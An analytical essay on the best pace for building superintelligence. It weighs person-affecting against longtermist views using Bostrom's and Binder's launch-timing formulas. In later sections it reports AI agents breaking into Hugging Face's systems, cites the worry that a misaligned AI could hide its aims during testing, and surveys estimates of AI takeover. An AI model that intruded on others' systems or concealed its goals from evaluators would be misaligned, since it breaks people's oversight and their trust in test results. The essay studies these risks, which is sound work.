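# Compromise on the Pace of AI Development between Person-Affecting and Longtermist Views

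## Why do person-affecting and longtermist views disagree about how fast to build advanced AI?

Superintelligence is the usual name for artificial intelligence that would far outperform people in nearly every field. Many researchers who think it is possible believe it might speed up medicine so much that doctors could cure most diseases and even reverse ageing, but also that it might slip out of human control and kill everyone. Slower development would delay the cures, but it could lower the risk of extinction by allowing more time for safety research. How good that trade is depends partly on facts about the technology. It also depends on whether we count only the interests of people who are alive or will be born whatever anyone decides, or also those of the far larger number who might live in the centuries and millennia to come.

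### Whose interests count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and the chance to create happy people is not in itself a reason to act. Jan Narveson gave the view a slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Elliott Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, traces its appeal to two claims that many people find intuitive. The first is that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because a person who never exists cannot be worse off.

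Thornley rejects person-affecting views, but he uses a choice between two charities to show how much they can affect our decisions. A $4,500 gift to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a child, who would then live about 70 more years. The same gift to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, might raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If a surviving humanity produces a hundred quadrillion lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds 700 years of life in expectation, ten times as many as the first. Someone with a person-affecting view can still choose to save the child, because nearly all of those 700 years belong to people who may never exist.

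Person-affecting views differ in whose interests they count. Presentists exclude people not yet born, while necessitarians exclude people whose existence depends on the choice being made. Many versions also hold that we have no duty to create happy people but a firm duty not to create miserable ones. So someone who holds such a view can have reason to fear a future full of suffering even if nobody now alive would see it.

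Who "will exist anyway" is unclear when the choice is about pace, because the pace can itself affect who is born. Theron Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a policy of cutting carbon emissions that changes when and how couples conceive. The effects spread until, two centuries later, nobody alive would have existed without the policy. Delaying a technology as disruptive as superintelligence by several years would presumably do the same. A woman born in 2080 after a hasty launch could hardly complain that people should have waited, because then she would never have been born. On what Thornley calls narrow person-affecting views, the choice of pace therefore depends almost entirely on how it affects people who are already alive. Holders of wide views pair up the different people who would be born on each path and compare how well they fare, so they also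 care whether a slower pace would give later generations better lives. The mere absence of later generations is not a loss on either kind of view.

To a longtermist, the loss of all future generations is the greatest loss there could be. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, describes longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-run future is among the chief moral priorities of the present. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and William MacAskill defend the stronger thesis that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. In their lowest scenario, ten billion people a century live on Earth for the million years or so that a mammal species might last, which makes a hundred trillion future lives. In their highest, digital minds settle the Milky Way and the total is 10^45.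 Uncertainty about the large figures matters less than one would expect. A 50% chance of no future lives only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years makes it about a hundred times the lowest estimate.

### What a percentage point of risk is worth

On a utilitarian view, we should maximise the chance that humanity ever becomes a technologically advanced civilisation and care little about when. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) observed in *Astronomical Waste* that such a civilisation could support a vast population across the reachable universe, so each year of delay forfeits a great many good lives. But the future could last for billions of years, and a delay loses only a small part of it, whereas extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than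 10 million years to cut existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) by one percentage point.

Bostrom added in the same paper that the balance changes for a utilitarian who counts only existing people, who must weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. Bostrom (2026) examined that case at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared developing AI to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics had used. A patient with advanced heart disease might live some months without a bypass operation, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill him within the hour, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, and Bostrom argues that the same is true of forgoing superintelligence,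 since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

A rough calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how far apart the two views are. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. One percentage point of extinction risk, spread over the 8 billion people now alive, comes to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only the living, and who assumes that a successful launch would have saved everyone who dies during a delay, should therefore accept a delay of up to about 15 months to remove one percentage point of risk. Someone who also counts future people, even at Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, adds a trillion expected lives to the same percentage point, equal to about 16,000 years of deaths at the present rate. The calculation treats a death at 85 like a death at 5, and it uses today's death rate, which is about a third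 of the steady one-in-forty yearly chance of death that Bostrom assumes in his model. With his figure, someone who counts only the living would wait only about five months. Corrections of this size are small compared with the difference between the two views, which is about four orders of magnitude.

The surgery analogy also has a weak point, because a patient decides for himself, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for 8 billion people, including those who would refuse the operation. This problem arises in Bostrom's simplest calculation, where the only options are to launch at once or never. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, it would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens expected life whenever (1 − *x*)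 × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

In a note, Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch would kill. The same calculation then supports a launch that is certain to kill 96% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Many who think that only existing people count would reject that conclusion. Pummer, for example, holds that the reasons for and against an act depend on what particular individuals could say for or against it, and the 96% could object strongly. So the very high tolerance for risk follows from concern for existing people only if one also adds up years of life across people, so that long lives for a few can outweigh early deaths for nearly everyone else.

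### Why neither view settles the pace

Person-affecting views can support delay, just as longtermist views can, because extinction would also kill people who are alive now. Pummer denies that the happiness of possible future people gives anyone a duty to prevent extinction, but he still holds that there is moral pressure to prevent it. If the danger is high and a few years of research would cut it sharply, people who care only about themselves and their contemporaries should want to wait for that research.

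A high enough estimate of the danger can turn a person-affecting view against building advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain and call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). With a 99% chance of disaster, Bostrom's calculation gives an expected 14 years of life if superintelligence is launched today and 40 without it, so even the most self-interested reader should support the ban. Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead* attacks Bostrom's paper as a plea for accelerating AI. In it, he gives his age as 58 and worries about being killed before he reaches 65, a clearly person-affecting concern. On this point, he and Bostrom seem to disagree less about whose lives matter than about what a superintelligence would do.

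Longtermists also have reasons not to wait forever. During a delay, other dangers continue, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and a well-behaved superintelligence might help to contain them. This background risk is the yearly chance of extinction for humanity, or of death for an individual, for as long as AI is delayed. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed it against the one-off risk of launching. In the model, it is surprisingly easy for a launch risk of a few per cent to be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, though Binder calls any such estimate very speculative. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. A pause could also lead to the permanent abandonment of superintelligence, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could go wrong. A longtermist would then lose much of the future that the pause was meant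 to protect. On Bostrom's reading, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a very long delay.

How much reason longtermists have to delay AI also depends on whether AI systems that replaced humanity would create a valuable future, which hardly matters on person-affecting views. Greaves and MacAskill use the word "human" to include descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If AI systems wiped out humanity and went on to build a civilisation of conscious, flourishing minds, some of the value of the far future might survive. Nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or would care about anything worth caring about. A longtermist who thinks such a civilisation is likely has less reason to delay than one who expects an empty universe. For somebody who counts only people alive now, valuable successors would not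 make 8 billion deaths any less bad.

A person-affecting thinker who puts the chance of disaster at 60% and expects rapid progress in safety may want a longer delay than a longtermist who puts the chance at 0.5% and expects no such progress. When people disagree about pace because their forecasts differ, better evidence might help them, but a moral compromise would not help much.

### Pace as a choice of date, and the case for a compromise

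Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence rather than whether to, since waiting can make a launch safer, just as a heart patient can wait for a better surgeon. He treats a launch as a single moment when people deploy superintelligence at scale. He admits that the real process would probably be a gradual series of advances and deployments, but he thinks the main trade-offs carry over. The catastrophe probability, which is the chance that a launch on a given date kills everyone, falls as safety work proceeds, but people die and face other dangers during the wait. Each moral view, combined with beliefs about these quantities, implies a preferred launch date, and a formula can turn that into a number of years to wait.

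Treating the dispute as one about when to launch advanced AI, rather than whether to launch it, makes a compromise possible. If one side wants a delay of two years and the other a delay of eighty, there are many delays in between that both might prefer to the other side's first choice. There are two quite different reasons why either side should look for such a compromise.

The first applies to a single person. Someone can find Narveson's slogan persuasive and also find it monstrous to be indifferent to the loss of every later generation. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and one proposal for acting under it is to imagine a parliament in which delegates for the rival theories bargain. Bostrom, for example, has written a leading argument on each side. In a foreword to an online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned to analyse timing from the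 impersonal standpoint too, which counts future generations, but set it aside for later work. He warns there that an all-things-considered verdict on the best date would have to include other factors.

The second reason is that people with firm, opposing convictions have to live with the same launch date for superintelligence. Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader commenting on the LessWrong edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the person-affecting standpoint obviously should not be the basis on which societies decide. Bostrom replied that societies usually decide on a far narrower basis than the interests of everyone alive. A government that weighed the lives of all 8 billion people equally would indeed be unusual. But Bostrom's reply describes how governments behave, and it gives longtermists no reason to accept the result.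 Neither camp can set the date alone, since, as Bostrom stresses, nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and the actors who influence it want different things. Someone torn between the two theories eventually has to act on some mixture of them, but opposing camps can refuse a deal and go on building or campaigning for a ban.

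## How long a delay would each view choose on its own?

Before the two camps can bargain over a launch date, each needs to know which date it would choose on its own. To compare their answers, suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts this risk by a fifth every year, to 16% after one year and 12.8% after two. People now alive can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch, as in Bostrom's simplest calculation. The background risk of extinction while the world waits is 0.1% a year. Nobody knows the true values. The results for this example are new calculations using Bostrom's and Binder's formulas, and neither of them published these numbers.

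### The best date for people now alive

The highest risk Bostrom found acceptable in a choice between launching now and never, about 97%, depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it gave people only 20 more years on average, perhaps because ageing itself proved hard to treat, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom's timing model, which lets people wait, gives each person a constant yearly chance of death, *m*₀ before a launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and one of 1,400 years to *m*₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. The 40 years is an average that hides large differences by age. Safety research lowers the catastrophe probability *P* at a continuous rate *r*, and a cut of a fifth each year corresponds to *r* = 0.223. If the probability today is *p*₀, then after *t*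 years it is *P*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and someone who lives under a plan to launch at *t* can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*₁ years.

The first part is the years she can expect to live before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years she could have afterwards, multiplied by her chance of being alive at launch and by the chance that the launch goes well.

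The best date is where *E* stops rising. To find it, consider what someone still alive gains and loses by waiting a little longer. She gets the extra time itself. The launch also becomes safer at a rate of *rP* a year, and each percentage point of safety is worth 14 years to her. Against that, she may die first, at a rate of *m*₀ a year, and lose her chance of a successful launch. At today's 20% risk, waiting adds expected life at a rate of about 63 years per year of delay and costs 28, so she should wait. By the time the risk has fallen to 9.8%, the gain and the loss are both 31.6 years, and after that she loses more than she gains. The general rule is to launch as soon as

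*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

This is the launch threshold for people now alive. In the example it is 9.8%, and the risk reaches it after 3.2 years.

A higher death rate before launch, *m*₀, raises the threshold because more people die during the wait. A higher death rate after launch, *m*₁, lowers it because people gain less from launching. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold in the example would be 3.4% and the wait 8 years, so the short delay depends on optimism about medicine as well as on whose interests count. Faster safety progress, *r*, also lowers the threshold because each year of research then removes more risk. Today's risk, *p*₀, affects how long the world must wait to reach the threshold but not the threshold itself, so people who disagree about today's risk can still agree on the threshold.

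If *r* is zero, the rule gives a threshold of 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀, which is 97%. That figure, from the now-or-never calculation, therefore applies only if safety research achieves nothing. Even slow progress of 10% a year lowers the threshold to 19%.

One might expect slow progress to call for a long wait, but Bostrom found that very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. When research barely reduces the danger, a delay costs lives and buys almost nothing. When it reduces the danger very quickly, the risk becomes tolerable within a year or two, and there is no reason to go on. Starting from a 20% risk, people now alive should launch at once if progress is below about 9% a year. The longest wait the formula can give from that starting point is 3.3 years, at progress of about 24% a year. Longer delays need a much higher starting risk as well as slow progress. Bostrom's table gives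 14.3 years for a risk of 80% that falls by 1% a year, and 58 years for a risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year. (It also gives 14.3 years for a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, which looks like a misprint, since the formula gives about 31.)

### The best date for longtermists

Binder's model has the same shape but a different goal. It looks for the date that gives humanity the best chance of ever realising its potential, and it assumes this matters so much that one can ignore whatever people enjoy or suffer beforehand. If the background risk of extinction is *d* a year, humanity's chance of lasting *t* years without superintelligence is e^(−*dt*). Its overall chance of success is that figure multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

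*S*(*t*) = e^(−*dt*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)).

A short further delay makes the launch safer at a rate of *rP* a year. It also exposes humanity to the background risk, which costs *d* × (1 − *P*) a year. The two are equal, and the longtermist should launch, when

*P* = *d* / (*d* + *r*).

In the example this threshold is 0.45%, and the risk falls to it after 17.0 years. Waiting is an easy decision for a longtermist in the early years. In the first year, research lowers the probability of catastrophe by four percentage points, while the chance that something else wipes out humanity is a tenth of a point. After 17 years, research lowers the probability by only about a tenth of a point a year, which equals the yearly risk from other causes.

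Binder's rule is the same as Bostrom's if one sets *m*₁ to zero and replaces a person's risk of death with humanity's risk of extinction. Setting *m*₁ to zero would only raise the 9.8% threshold to 10.1%. Nearly all of the gap between 3 and 17 years therefore comes from the risk in each year of waiting, which is a 2.5% chance of death for an average person or a 0.1% chance of extinction for humanity. Under Binder's rule, the best date is the one that gives humanity the highest chance of surviving to produce future people, whether there would be a hundred trillion of them or 10^45.

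The two dates are 13.8 years apart however dangerous a launch would be today, so long as the risk starts above 9.8%. If the risk today were 50% instead of 20%, people now alive should wait 7.3 years and longtermists 21.1. The gap changes with how fast safety improves, as this table shows for a starting risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Yearly cut in catastrophe probability | Threshold for people now alive | Their best delay | Longtermist threshold | Longtermist best delay |
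|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 9.0% | 79 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 0.94% | 29 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 0.45% | 17 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 0.14% | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 0.04% | 2.7 years |

With rapid progress, the two sides would choose delays about a year and a half apart, so they have little to bargain over. Their choices differ most when progress is slow but not negligible. If progress were only 0.1% a year, the longtermist threshold for launching would be a 50% risk, and both sides would launch immediately if the risk started at 20%.

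### How uncertain is the background risk?

The longtermist answer depends on the background risk of extinction, which nobody can measure. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century. If the true risk were 0.01% a year, the best delay in the example would be 27 years, and if it were 1%, the best delay would be 6.9 years. Each tenfold increase in the risk shortens the delay by about a decade. A longtermist who put the risk at 2.5% a year would want to launch after 3.1 years, almost the same date as people who care only about the living.

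The wait also depends on how much of the background risk superintelligence would remove. Binder assumes a successful launch makes humanity permanently safe. If a successful launch only halved the background risk, and one counted the expected years of human survival, the threshold would fall to 0.22% and the wait would grow to about 20 years. If it removed none, a longtermist would have no safety reason to launch, though a richer or happier future might still be a reason.

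Binder also concludes that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should always launch eventually, however dangerous the system, because extinction is otherwise certain in the end and even a small chance of surviving the launch is better. But disarmament or better defences against pandemics could reduce the background risk without superintelligence, and a longtermist who expects it to shrink towards zero could reasonably wait much longer than the formula suggests, or forever. Anyone who expects the years before launch to become more dangerous, for example because weaker AI systems help people make bioweapons, should want a shorter delay.

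Binder argues that because selfish actors should accept a higher risk, publishing a safety technique might increase the danger. If the technique brings the risk below a selfish government's threshold but leaves it above humanity's, it could prompt a launch. In the example, this does not happen if selfish actors are the only ones who matter, because they would launch without the technique once the risk reached 9.8%. The technique would at worst lead them to launch sooner, at a risk no higher than that. It would do harm only if the delay it cut short was useful for some other reason, such as giving more cautious people time to stop the launch.

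### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom tested whether his result holds under other ways of valuing a long life. He first added a discount rate, so that a year of life counts for less the further away it is, apart from the risk of dying before then, which the model already includes. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years at today's value and 40 years are worth about 18, so a successful launch multiplies the value of a life by less than two instead of by 35. Adding the discount rate, ρ, to the denominator changes the formula to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + ρ + *r*). In the example, the threshold falls to 8.7% and the delay rises from 3.2 years to 3.7.

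That is a small change, but discounting matters far more when safety progress is slow. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 0.1% a year, discounting raises Bostrom's best delay from zero to 142 years. It also lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never case from 97% to 44%.

He then supposed that life after launch would be better as well as longer. With a 3% discount rate, the best delay in the example would be 1.5 years if each year were twice as good, and less than four months if each were ten times as good. However good that life would be, people would still want the best chance of living to enjoy it, so the threshold can never rise above (*m*₀ + ρ) / (*m*₀ + ρ + *r*). That limit is 19.8% in the example, so even an infinitely good future would justify waiting about 19 days if the risk started at 20%.

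Better lives after launch also reverse the effect of discounting. An impatient person who expects only a longer life delays launch to put off the danger, but one who expects a much better life launches sooner so that it can start. The same happens with longtermists. Someone who used Binder's model with a 3% discount rate would have a threshold of 12% and launch after 2.2 years, sooner than people who count only the living and do not discount. But it is doubtful that this person would still be a longtermist, because at that rate a life a thousand years from now counts for less than a trillionth of a life today.

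Finally, Bostrom allowed for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though it leaves their expected remaining lifespan unchanged. He therefore assumed that doubling a lifespan makes it only about 67% more valuable, basing this figure on studies of how people trade off length of life in health decisions. With this added to the 3% discount rate and the doubled quality of life, the best delay in the example rises from 1.5 to 2.7 years, at a risk of about 11%.

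Under all these assumptions, people now alive want to launch within four years in the example. Longtermists would choose a date close to that only if they assumed a much higher background risk or used a discount rate that most of them would reject. All the calculations assume that safety improves at a steady rate. In Bostrom's later models, safety improves faster once researchers can study the finished system, which changes when a pause is most useful.

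### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

Häggström objects that, under Bostrom's model, an immediate launch is sometimes best even when the chance of disaster is 95%. He is right, but in the published tables this happens only when safety does not improve at all, and by the formula it happens only when progress is slower than about 0.06% a year. The example better shows the model's results when research works reasonably well. In that case, launching today would be a mistake even for people who care only about themselves and their contemporaries.

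The lower figure does not resolve every moral worry about the 97%. Under Bostrom's rule, a 9.8% chance of killing everyone is still no worse than a launch certain to kill 9.8% of people, or about 780 million. A defender could reply that if nobody knows who will die, each person faces the same odds either way and has the same reason to accept them. This will not persuade someone who thinks an act must be justifiable to the people it actually kills. Longtermists would also refuse to treat the two launches alike, though they would consider the gamble with everyone's lives far worse, because it might end humanity's future.

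Bostrom also suggests that people might tolerate an even higher chance of losing control of superintelligence, perhaps as high as 100%, since it is far from certain that such a system would kill everyone. That would be reassuring only if the survivors had good lives. The model would count a launch that left billions of people alive but miserable as a success, because Binder deliberately leaves out such outcomes to keep the model simple. Anyone who thinks such outcomes are likely should have a lower launch threshold on either view.

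Another complaint is about how people will use the paper. Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring the person-affecting perspective a deniability clause, which would let him disown reckless policies while lending them support. A reader of the forum edition predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and the general case for speed but forget the assumptions. Bostrom replied that this was plausible. He said he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct or as his all-things-considered view, but that it might be part of a more complicated view and so was worth analysing separately.

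This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but his wording sometimes claims more than the analysis supports. In the PDF he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the forum edition he uses "plausible". "Plausible" is better, because the conclusion depends on a medical revolution that has not happened and a risk that nobody can measure.

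Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström's 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, had argued that informed consent is essential. He accepts that requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom's answer to the forum reader, who had said that the analysis put a utilitarian planner in place of the patient, applies here too. He replied that patients make the final decision about surgery, but it can still help them if someone works out the trade-offs. That seems right, since a majority could in principle consent to a launch in three years or in seventeen. But it leaves open who would ask them, and Bostrom himself expects processes that are neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate to settle the outcome.

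The more damaging objection is that the calculation gets people's interests wrong. Häggström suspects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept to live to 1,000, would refuse even 1%. He offers no survey evidence, but his guess seems plausible. Ordinary caution about lifespan cannot explain such a refusal. Without discounting, the curvature Bostrom uses to model that caution lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never case only from 97% to 93%. Someone who refuses a 1% risk must see almost no value in the extra centuries, doubt that they would ever get them, or care about something other than the length of a life.

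Many people clearly care about other things. The forum reader mentioned wanting one's children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to understand the world one lives in. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better. He agreed that his analysis left out the wish for the world not to end, and said it belonged in the analysis of extinction risk he had set aside.

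His answer about parents and children is fair, because moving concern from one living person to another does not obviously change the average. The wish for humanity to continue is different, because few people have an equally strong wish for it to end, so little cancels it out. People can also hold this wish without thinking it good to create happy people. If everyone now alive in the example cared about humanity's survival as much as about their own 1,400 years, their best delay would be about six years, roughly twice as long as before but still much shorter than the longtermist's 17.

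## When does a longer pause stop buying much safety?

In the example, each year of research cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by a fifth, so each year of waiting removes less risk than the year before. Over four years the probability falls from 20% to 16%, 12.8%, 10.2% and 8.2%, a drop of four percentage points in the first year and only two in the fourth. The number of deaths caused by waiting hardly changes from year to year. In the first year, research saves about 312 million of the people now alive, in expectation, while about 158 million die who would have survived an immediate launch. In the fourth year, research saves about 148 million, and waiting causes about 164 million such deaths.

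The next table extends this calculation, which is new and uses the example's assumptions. The last column is humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

| Delay | Catastrophe probability at launch | People now alive who survive the launch | Humanity's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6.40 billion | 80.0% |
| 1 year | 16% | 6.55 billion | 83.9% |
| 2 years | 12.8% | 6.64 billion | 87.0% |
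| 3 years | 10.2% | 6.66 billion | 89.5% |
| 4 years | 8.2% | 6.65 billion | 91.4% |
| 5 years | 6.6% | 6.60 billion | 93.0% |
| 10 years | 2.1% | 6.10 billion | 96.9% |
| 17 years | 0.45% | 5.21 billion | 97.9% |

The number of survivors peaks with a pause of about three years. Humanity's chance of success keeps rising until year 17, but nearly three-quarters of the rise comes in the first five years and only one percentage point comes in the last seven. With the real death rate, which is about a third of the example's, the number of survivors would peak after seven or eight years, but each year would still add less safety than the one before.

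### A burst of progress once the system exists

Bostrom's second model drops the steady rate of safety progress and divides the wait into two phases, before and after a system capable enough to launch exists. In the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know how the final one will work, so he assumes moderate progress of 5% or 10% a year. In the second, they can run the real system under tight restrictions, look for the ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He expects this to produce a burst of progress lasting weeks to months. Progress then slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first. The burst is followed by a fast year, several slower years, and finally a long tail in which progress depends on fundamental research or new kinds of system.

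This is how the risk would fall in one of his scenarios if the capable system existed today and the risk started at 20%.

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast year | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Slower years | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Long tail | No end | 2% | 6.6% after ten more years |

In this scenario, the best pause for people now alive is 1.3 years, which covers the burst and the fast year. The launch threshold from the simpler model explains why, because it depends on how quickly the risk is falling. During the fast year the threshold is 7.8% and the risk stays above it, so waiting is worthwhile. When progress slows to 5% a year, the threshold jumps to 32%, far above the remaining risk of 10.5%, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. Another year would remove about half a percentage point of risk, and as many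 people would die during it as during any other year.

Bostrom considered eight scenarios, varying how far off the capable system is and how fast research goes outside the burst and the fast year. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause after the system exists ranges from none to 1.3 years. With a risk of 50% it ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years, and even at 99% it never exceeds 6.3 years. Most of these answers fall at the end of a stage, at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, so the pauses are short partly because of the stage lengths he chose. But when the risk starts at 20%, a longer fast stage would not change the answer much. If progress continued at 25% a year after the burst, the simple rule would still end the pause after about 2.3 years.

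Death rates could also change around the time a capable system appears, which would affect how long a pause is worthwhile. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be for the worse, since new medicines would still have to go through trials. If death rates doubled, the best pause in the scenario above would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months. An anti-ageing breakthrough that did not depend on launching superintelligence could lengthen the best pause. If it cut death rates to the level he expects after a launch, the best pause would be 5.1 years with a discount rate of 1.5%, but still 1.3 years with his usual 3%.

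The same model can favour a faster approach to the capable system. Suppose the system is ten years away and safety research meanwhile cuts the risk by only 5% a year. A year of approach then loses as many lives as a year of pause but reduces the risk much less than the burst does. If people now alive could skip the ten years entirely, their best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a 10.5% risk. If they could not shorten the approach, they would pause for 3.6 months at the end of it and launch at an 8.3% risk, nine years later than under the first plan. Bostrom calls the faster plan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

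Longtermists have much less reason to hurry toward advanced AI before a final pause. By Binder's formula, humanity's chance of success is 89.4% on the fast plan and 90.7% on the slow one. The model also assumes that hurrying does not itself make the system more dangerous, which is doubtful because rushing gives people less time to learn from weaker systems. Bostrom elsewhere counts such learning as a benefit of steady progress. So the two camps could agree on a pause near the end and still disagree about how fast to get there.

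### What is known about the speed of safety progress

Bostrom's yearly rates are assumptions that no measurements support. Researchers can count how often an AI system misbehaves in tests, but they cannot observe the probability of catastrophe falling from year to year, because it concerns a single event that has not happened. The figures that specialists published in 2025 and 2026 are also judgments.

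*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, takes over the world under five scenarios that differ in the time and effort available for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work and a slow transition, and the risk is 7%. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses up its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team does the work with little support from its company. In Plan E, there is almost no effort, and the risk is 75%.

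Cutting the risk by 21% each year would take it from 75% to 7% in ten years, and that rate is very close to the one in the example. But two points don't show how the risk falls between them, and most of the fall could come in the first year. The plans also differ in political support, money and skill, so ten years of waiting alone would presumably not bring the risk down to 7%. An AI takeover also might not kill everyone.

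Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more pessimistic about short pauses. He co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that a few months would probably not be enough to make superintelligence safe and that the work would probably take more than a year. He expects that developers will have to stop several times along the way to reassess and perhaps repeat a training run with a different design. Even if governments carried out the whole plan, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

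That is twice Greenblatt's figure for a delay of similar length, though the two estimates are for slightly different events. Both figures are far above the 2.1% that remains after ten years in the example. If either is right, the example overstates how much a long delay can achieve or understates the danger at the start.

AI systems that do safety research could make each year of a pause add much more safety. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the alignment problem in a decade without AI help. He thinks a billion AI researchers, as good as human ones and working a hundred times as fast, could plausibly solve it within a few years. But those AIs must be honest and share their developers' aims, which is part of the problem they are meant to solve. They may also speed up work that is easy to check, such as programming, much more than work on questions where a wrong answer can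 look convincing.

Some developers think a few rounds of repair might be enough. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy of testing a system for signs of misalignment, going back to an earlier step if they appear, and trying again. The hypothesis is that this process is fairly likely to produce a system with no warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that such a system is very likely to be safe in that respect. The essay presents this as uncertain. If the hypothesis is right, most of the benefit of a pause could come within months. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for an imaginary AI company, treats a coordinated pause of more than about four months as long.

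Kokotajlo's main objection to relying on such repairs is that the worst failures may be hidden. Luisa Rodriguez asked him why companies could not simply learn from each mistake, as OpenAI would after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026. He replied that a misaligned system that understood its situation might conceal its aims until it no longer needed to. In that case, test results could improve quickly during a pause while the real danger hardly changed. This is a serious problem for any argument that infers steep returns from visible progress, because the evidence would look much the same whether or not the danger had fallen.

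### The case for a much longer halt

Progress on safety might also start slowly and speed up later. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a global ban through a treaty of unlimited duration. They also suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could help humanity make the transition safely. Such people would need decades to be born, grow up and learn the field. On this view, the first years of a halt would prepare for safety gains that come much later.

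If that is right, compromising on a short pause could be worse for both sides than launching immediately. Suppose the risk stays at 20% for 15 years while researchers develop a new theory, then falls to 2% by year 20. With the example's other figures, people now alive can expect 1,120 years of life with an immediate launch and about 850 with a launch after 20 years, so they would rather launch at once. Longtermists would wait the full 20 years, which gives humanity a 96% chance of success. A six-year pause would leave people now alive with about 970 expected years and humanity with a chance of success slightly below the 80% it has today.

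Institutions may need a long time too. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised a 2023 debate in which some participants wanted to pause until governments had built a regulator able to inspect advanced AI systems. Laws, inspectors and treaties depend on people reaching agreement, and a capable AI system may speed that up less than it speeds up technical work. Kokotajlo similarly expects AI advisers to speed up social change, but thinks it will remain slower than technical change because people will still think at their usual pace. If safety depends mainly on institutions, Bostrom's burst could be small.

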